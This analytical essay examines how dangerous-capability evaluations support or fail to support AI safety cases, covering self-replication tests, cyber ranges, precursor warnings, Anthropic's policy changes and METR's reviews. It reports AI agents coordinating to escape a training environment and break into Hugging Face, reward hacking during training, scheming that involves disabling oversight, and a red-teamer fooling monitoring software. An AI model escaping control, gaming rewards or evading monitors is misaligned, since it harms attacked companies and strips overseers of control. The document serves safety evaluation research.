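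The two organisations also describe the outcome differently. OpenAI writes that the collective completed its objectives. METR found that, in the period it studied, the agents never achieved their goal of finding a general way around the scorer. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means the intrusion, but succeeding at the intrusion does not show that the agents achieved their overall goal.

#### What earlier tests had concluded

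The incident would refute premise 1 only if a model had failed a proxy for this kind of attack and then carried it out. No known published test has indicated that these models could not carry out such an attack. The incident therefore shows a risk that tests of single agents can miss, but it is not a confirmed case of an invalid proxy.

Failure on an impossible exercise can be misleading, because every system fails it, including dangerous ones. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 exercises. These made up 22% of the total, but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Someone who looked only at whether the agents solved their exercises would have seen failures on many of these, while agents from the same evaluation were breaking into a real company.

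OpenAI reports that agents were already leaving one another messages during training in May, and that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in late June. Incident responders did not recognise the importance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warning signs. The agents' cooperation was visible before the attack, which suggests that better monitoring of ordinary runs could have revealed it even if the standard tests did not.

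OpenAI calls the incident an outlier scenario that combined impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The longer OpenAI let the agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board, and some had far larger budgets than its products allow. An evaluation with short runs would probably have shown less of this behaviour.

OpenAI also found later that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This suggests that such attacks might be less common in ordinary use, but it does not support an inability argument, which has to hold with the safeguards removed.

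### Requirements that may bind any system

Some requirements come from the task itself, so even an inventive system can't avoid them. Every AI system needs computing power to run. A system that deliberately hides its aims from its developer needs some awareness of its situation, because otherwise it would have no reason to hide anything. If evaluators can test for a requirement like this, they can rule out a class of risks without listing the ways a system might act.

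Balesni and colleagues develop this idea for scheming. They argue that a scheming system must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals can influence whether it gets what it wants. It must also be able to realise that it should respond by playing along for a time, evading or disabling oversight, or changing the other party's goals, and then be able to act on this. They regard this basic ability as a prerequisite for all harmful behaviour from scheming models.

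This argument is stronger than one based on how people usually do something because it follows largely from the definition of scheming, but that definition also limits it. Balesni and colleagues point out that a person or another AI system could train a model to carry out a harmful plan it could not have devised. A model might also cause harm openly. Failing a good test of this reasoning would therefore rule out scheming but not these other risks.

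Computing power is necessary, but any system in use already has some, so requiring it rules out no systems. Evaluators can instead test whether a system can obtain more, for example by renting a server. Many systems may fail that test, but a system may not need to pass it to carry out the dangerous task. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not have to rent the computers they ran on, because OpenAI supplied them. Many general requirements involve the same trade-off, since a broader requirement is easier to defend but rules out fewer systems.

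#### Do models work in human ways?

Another reply is that language models learn mainly from what people have written, so they will often approach a task as a person would. There is good evidence for this. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied 32 models and found that accuracy fell as problems became harder for people. Much of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident would also have been familiar to a security expert. OpenAI says that the group behaved in ways seen in coordinated attacks by traditional attackers. Human experts' list of paths is therefore likely to cover much of what an autonomous system would try.

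Millière and Rathkopf consider a similar objection, that human cognition is the right yardstick for systems trained on human data. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but researchers should not treat them as necessary conditions for competence. Likewise, knowing that a model often works like a person helps evaluators choose what to test first, but it does not establish Premise 1, which requires that a system never succeed at the dangerous task without the tested skill.

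The reply may also become weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results rather than resemblance to people. In its investigation, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by unintended means, and that this behaviour increased over a training run. One model had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and was rewarded. This shows that training can move a model away from the method its designers intended, though it doesn't prove that the model used a non-human strategy, since a person might have done the same.

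### Drawing the dependencies as a graph

Developers can make their claims about necessity easier to check by drawing them. Balesni and colleagues describe the evaluation of dangerous capabilities in four steps, which evaluators often follow without writing them all down:

1. They draw a capability graph, a diagram in which each point is a capability and each arrow shows that one capability depends on or influences another.
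2. They choose tasks that measure one or more of the capabilities.
3. They run the tasks and estimate the probability that the model can do each one.
4. They combine these estimates into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

Failing a test of A rules out D only if D depends on A. If A merely influences D, a system without A may just find D harder. When a graph uses the same arrow for both relations, readers cannot tell from it which failures rule out D.

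Evaluators can avoid this by writing the dependencies as a logical formula. Suppose the maintenance agent needs access to the pump controls (A) and either a way to send a command (B) or a way to mislead an engineer (C):

D requires A and (B or C)

Failing A, or failing both B and C, rules out D. Failing B alone does not, because C may take its place. The formula states the earlier rule about shared steps in a form that a reviewer can check line by line. If the reviewer thinks of another way to do D, they can add it to the formula and see whether the conclusion still follows.

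The formula depends on its list of capabilities being complete. Balesni and colleagues call this assumption capability set completeness, and say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it. They also require evaluators to test every capability in the graph, or to be confident that failure on the existing tests predicts failure on the missing tests. For an autonomous system, the main worry is a path that nobody has thought of, which would not appear in the graph.

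Capabilities can also reinforce one another, which this kind of graph cannot easily represent because its arrows are not allowed to form a loop. For example, a system could use a little money to rent computing power, use that to earn more money, and then rent more computing power. Separate tests might show that it has too little of either resource, even though it could build up both over time.

### Component tests for self-replication

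In 2023, ARC tried to assess whether GPT-4 could perform a dangerous task, self-replication. A system that can copy itself onto other computers would be harder to shut down. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills involved. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

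The 11 tests cover four components, obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. Each sounds necessary, but a system might avoid some of them, often with help:

| Component | Possible reason it is not necessary |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | The system uses a model through an online account, as in ARC's test of GPT-4, or its weights are already public |
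| Obtaining computing power | A person provides it |
| Copying the model onto the computer | A person installs it |
| Keeping access | The harm takes only a few hours |

How serious these exceptions are depends on the dangerous task. If the task is for a system to run its own weights on new computers for a long time without help, the components follow almost directly from the description. If the risk model includes a willing accomplice, several components could be unnecessary. Even if the system must act without help, evaluators would have to justify the individual tests as well as the components. One test requires models to pass the identity checks required for financial services, but a system that obtained computing power without using such a service would not need that skill.

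An average score is also a poor basis for ruling out replication, and the results for each component are more useful. If all four components are necessary, a model that always succeeds at three and never at the fourth cannot replicate, even though its average is 75%. The AI Security Institute found that the best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled with copying themselves and keeping access. If those later stages are necessary, the models' weakness there is the best evidence for the institute's judgement that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

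Struggling with a task is different from being unable to do it. If a model succeeded 60% of the time at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it could try each step up to three times, with independent attempts, it would complete all four about 77% of the time. Real attempts would be harder, because the system would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing, and a failed attempt might alert someone. The institute's tests are also simplified, so success on them does not guarantee success in real conditions. The results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

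None of this measures whether a model would try to replicate. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute said there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. That matters for the overall risk, but a model that has never tried to replicate may still be able to.

It is also unclear whether a system needs to replicate to escape human control. The AI Security Institute describes self-replication as one of the prerequisites for evading control. But in the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents left their isolated environment and attacked another company. They did not need to copy themselves because OpenAI had already started all of them. They did not stay out of control for long. OpenAI found the suspicious activity on July 19 and reported that it had shut down all work involving that family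 of research models by July 23. A system that had copied itself onto computers outside OpenAI's reach would have been much harder to stop. Self-replication may therefore be necessary for a lasting loss of control in some settings, but a system can do serious harm without it.

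## When models start to pass the tests

A model that fails a necessary proxy cannot do the dangerous task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. For example, anyone who can drive a loaded lorry can drive a car, so a haulage firm can turn away an applicant who fails a car test. But an applicant who passes may never have driven a lorry. A pass would show that a model can do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy were sufficient for success at that task.

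If a model passes a proxy test, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous task, though the pass doesn't show that the model can do it. The developer can look for a harder test or another kind of evidence, or it can treat the model as dangerous and rely on safeguards.

### How soon a failure expires

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a developer had argued when Opus 4.6 came out in February that no model could take over such a network alone, that argument would have held for only about two months.

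The failures are still evidence about Opus 4.6 under the test conditions, but they are weak evidence about later models. Even the same product can change. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A safety case therefore has to specify which version the evaluators tested.

Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still account for at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of a change. It includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps. The April version could not complete the range, but the May version did in 3 of 10 attempts.

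AISI pointed out that the model's April failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary IT systems. An attacker who already had access to a water company's pump controls might not have needed the skill the model lacked.

AISI also estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Suppose a dangerous task is k times as long as the longest task a model can reliably do. If length were all that mattered, later models would reach it after log₂(k) doublings:

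| Length of the dangerous task, compared with the model's limit | Time left if the limit doubles every 8 months | Time left if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9.4 months |
| 8 times | 24 months | 14.1 months |

A developer with a fourfold margin would have had to shorten its estimate by more than six months between November and February, even though its own model had not changed. AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction, and task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. The calculation is more useful for deciding when to test again than for estimating how long a model will be safe.

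#### What the passes left open

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and actions that would set off an alarm are not penalized. This makes the range easier than many real targets, so failing it is stronger evidence that a model is safe, and passing it is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

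AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) puts the totals at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had spent five months developing the range, and the models solved it the first time they were tested. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

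These passes are much stronger evidence of danger than those on The Last Ones, because the models had to find their own way through real security measures. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that no security team was watching the network and that AISI had switched off some of the usual Windows protections. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the passes do not show that the models could have managed that first step.

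Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), draws a similarly limited conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

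That last point makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure poor evidence of safety. The model had already taken part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, though not alone, so a model can help attack a real company without being able to break into Zero Energy. Evaluators need harder ranges to tell the best models apart, but failing a harder range rules out fewer dangerous abilities.

### Precursor capabilities and the warning gap

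Because failures expire so quickly, developers also test for precursor capabilities. If a model does not yet have the precursor, the developer assumes that it can safely go on to train a somewhat more capable one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set out what has to be true for that step. The main conditions are:

1. No model can develop the dangerous capability without the precursor.
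2. The proxy tasks measure the precursor properly, and evaluators elicit it fully.
3. The precursor appears well before the dangerous capability.
4. Evaluators test often enough to notice it in the meantime.
5. The developer tracks everything that makes its models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.

The first condition is that the proxy task must remain valid as models develop. If the precursor is finding software flaws, a later model that first becomes very good at tricking employees could break into a water company without ever showing that precursor skill. Testing for the skill more often would not help.

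The precursor may be necessary for the dangerous capability and still give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two may appear together if a third factor causes both. For example, a new way of training models to plan might improve their ability to find flaws and to carry out complete attacks at the same time. Better elicitation could do the same for an existing model.

If there is a gap, the developer also has to notice the precursor and respond before the gap closes. Let g be the time between the appearance of the precursor and the appearance of the danger, t the time between tests, and r the time the developer needs to test and respond. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test and nobody sees it until the next one. The developer is sure to respond in time only if:

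g ≥ t + r

With a gap of eight months, tests every six months and a response time of one month, the developer has at least a month to spare. If faster progress halves the gap to four months, the developer will respond too late about half the time, assuming the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests. Testing every three months would be just enough.

Anthropic faced this trade-off. Its first policy called for tests every three months and a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that its latest tests had been three days late, which had given its teams time to improve elicitation. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer and that current techniques could not predict one with confidence. The longer interval probably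 produced better tests, but it leaves more time for progress between them. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks a model can handle grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that models probably learn some capabilities in a fixed order. A model will likely learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. This is a convincing precursor because the harder task includes the easier one. But the leading models learned basic programming years ago, so developers can no longer use it to decide when to stop. A precursor much closer to the dangerous capability would give a more useful warning, but it would be harder to defend as necessary and would leave less time to act.

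A good record of past forecasts could justify more confidence. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that no such record existed, and that there might not be many generations of models in which to build one before dangerous models arrived.

### Why harder tests are scarce

Evaluators who want to rule out a capability need tasks that the best models still fail, and they are running out of such tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's software suite, only five take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. A model that can do 30% of tasks this long would still fail all five about 17% of the time, if its results were independent. With so few long tasks, METR could not set a tight upper limit on the time horizon of Opus 4.6. METR estimated it at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 60 hours.

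AISI has the same problem in cybersecurity. Only six tasks in its main suite take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but it is so low that failing a task under it does little to show that the task is beyond the model.

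New long tasks are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work (50 × 32 × 2). At an assumed $300 an hour, that would cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or checking the answers.

Time may be a greater constraint than money. Zero Energy took five months to build. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will slightly more than double in that time, so builders have to aim well beyond the best current model. The other methods evaluators could switch to are also slow. By the time the results of the laboratory trial with novices came out, developers had released newer models.

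In early 2026, one forecaster called it likely that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced systems. The forecaster gave no probability. The results on Zero Energy fit the forecast for cybersecurity, where progress has been unusually fast and the answers are easy to check. They are weaker evidence about fields such as laboratory biology.

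### From ruling out danger to relying on safeguards

Developers began to act before their tests were conclusive. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as "High" in biology. It said it did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

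A "cannot rule out" statement describes the state of the evidence and gives little information about how dangerous the model is, since a developer could make it whether it put the chance of danger at 3% or 60%. The suspicion about Astra proved well founded, at least by OpenAI's own definition, when OpenAI rated the model Critical in September. According to Anews, the AISI researchers said in December that their results supported this level for both Astra models. A precautionary rating is useful in practice because the developer has to apply safeguards while the question is still open and no longer gains anything from a test that is too hard.

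Anthropic went through a similar change with automated research. Anthropic (2026) determined on February 10 that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would have triggered stricter requirements. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy did not yet require one.

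Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, but says Anthropic cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It replaces fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. The argument about sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to add monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive.

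The new policy also weakens Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic had previously committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to adopting those on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses, careless ones may take the lead. Under the new policy, readers can no longer infer from a model crossing a threshold that Anthropic will meet a fixed standard of safety.

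Failure is also hard to interpret when developers test safeguards. They usually ask a red team to get past the safeguards, and a red team that fails may have missed a method that an attacker would find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a METR researcher with access to the company's internal systems played a misbehaving AI model and managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very difficult to do the same, because they do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, so it can become outdated, as can a conclusion drawn from a failed capability test.

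### METR's review of the automated research argument

In its first Risk Report under the new policy, also from February 2026, Anthropic had to assess a model that had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. It argued in one section that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR examined the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

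Anthropic first claimed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It then treated AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields, such as weapons development, on the assumption that models would automate AI research first. Its main evidence for the first claim was a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

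#### The survey

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic did not follow up with the other 11, who could have misunderstood it in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may find it harder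 to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the higher risk level, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, because its own trials had shown that software developers are bad at estimating how AI affects their work.

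#### The steps after the survey

Even a better survey would not have completed the argument. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction of the research. The danger Anthropic described therefore does not require full automation, and showing that a model cannot fully automate research does not rule out the danger.

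METR thought the "early proxy" claim was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. For instance, Anthropic could have compared how AI systems and human experts perform in several fields. Without such a comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a model might automate some other dangerous research first.

METR rated each claim separately, and its ratings show where it thought the argument was weak:

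| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR thus agreed with Anthropic's starting point and conclusion but did not clearly agree with the step between them. It reached the conclusion largely on other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and in the months since the model's release, nobody had credibly reported it automating a key field. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic.

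#### What the updated version changed

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. The original assessed the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version left out two criticisms because METR assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

The more serious criticism concerned the claim that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five people it followed up with never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. Only 15 people had said that the chance was below 50%, some of them after the follow-up. The other, minor criticism was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the Risk Report left out that word and so slightly overstated the result.

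The corrections made the report's description of the survey more accurate but didn't strengthen the survey as evidence. METR kept its other objections, still judged the evidence inadequate, and recommended that readers use the original version.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not do so, and it asked for no redactions. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. Outside review is also not yet routine. Anthropic published another Risk Report in August, and Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an external review of that report but had not.

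### When the absence of evidence counts

METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of something that had not happened. It used the same kind of reasoning more widely in its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the most capable models inside four companies. METR's summary of the report, which covers March to June 2026, lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the grounds for its findings on what AI agents could do. It gives a similar ground for its findings on whether they would try to do harm.

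Such an absence can be good evidence if people would probably have noticed and reported the capability had it existed. Let d be the chance of a report if the capability exists, and assume that there are no false reports. Then:

Pr(D | no reports) = (1 − d) × Pr(D) ÷ [(1 − d) × Pr(D) + Pr(not D)]

Starting from a 10% chance that a model has the capability, the result depends almost entirely on d:

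| Chance of a report if the capability exists (d) | Chance of the capability after no reports |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

For Opus 4.6 and automated research, d is probably high. Many people had used the model for months, and a company that could replace its researchers with it would have had good reason to do so and little chance of hiding the effects. METR also had test results that supported the same conclusion. Its review therefore seems justified in using the absence of reports as evidence, though an estimate of how soon such reports should have appeared would have strengthened the argument.

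The same lack of reports would mean much less for a covert attack, because criminals do not announce their methods. It would also mean little for a model that only a company's own staff had used, unless outsiders could inspect the company's records. METR had unusual access of this kind in its wider assessment, including to incidents that companies had reported privately. Such access raises d, but not to certainty. Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have told anyone who asked that it knew of no agents cooperating without permission, because its staff had not recognised the warning signs.

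For its findings on capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used their agents, as well as absences. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It also warned that more robust operations would become substantially more plausible within months. But the *Progress Report* does not list the absences METR considered noteworthy or state how likely METR thought contrary evidence would have been, so readers cannot work out how much the absences added to the other evidence.

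Evidence that something has not happened in the real world also comes too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The months of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 began only after Anthropic had released it. A developer can use an older model's record to argue that a new one is safe only if the new one is not much more capable, and on The Last Ones that assumption failed within two months.
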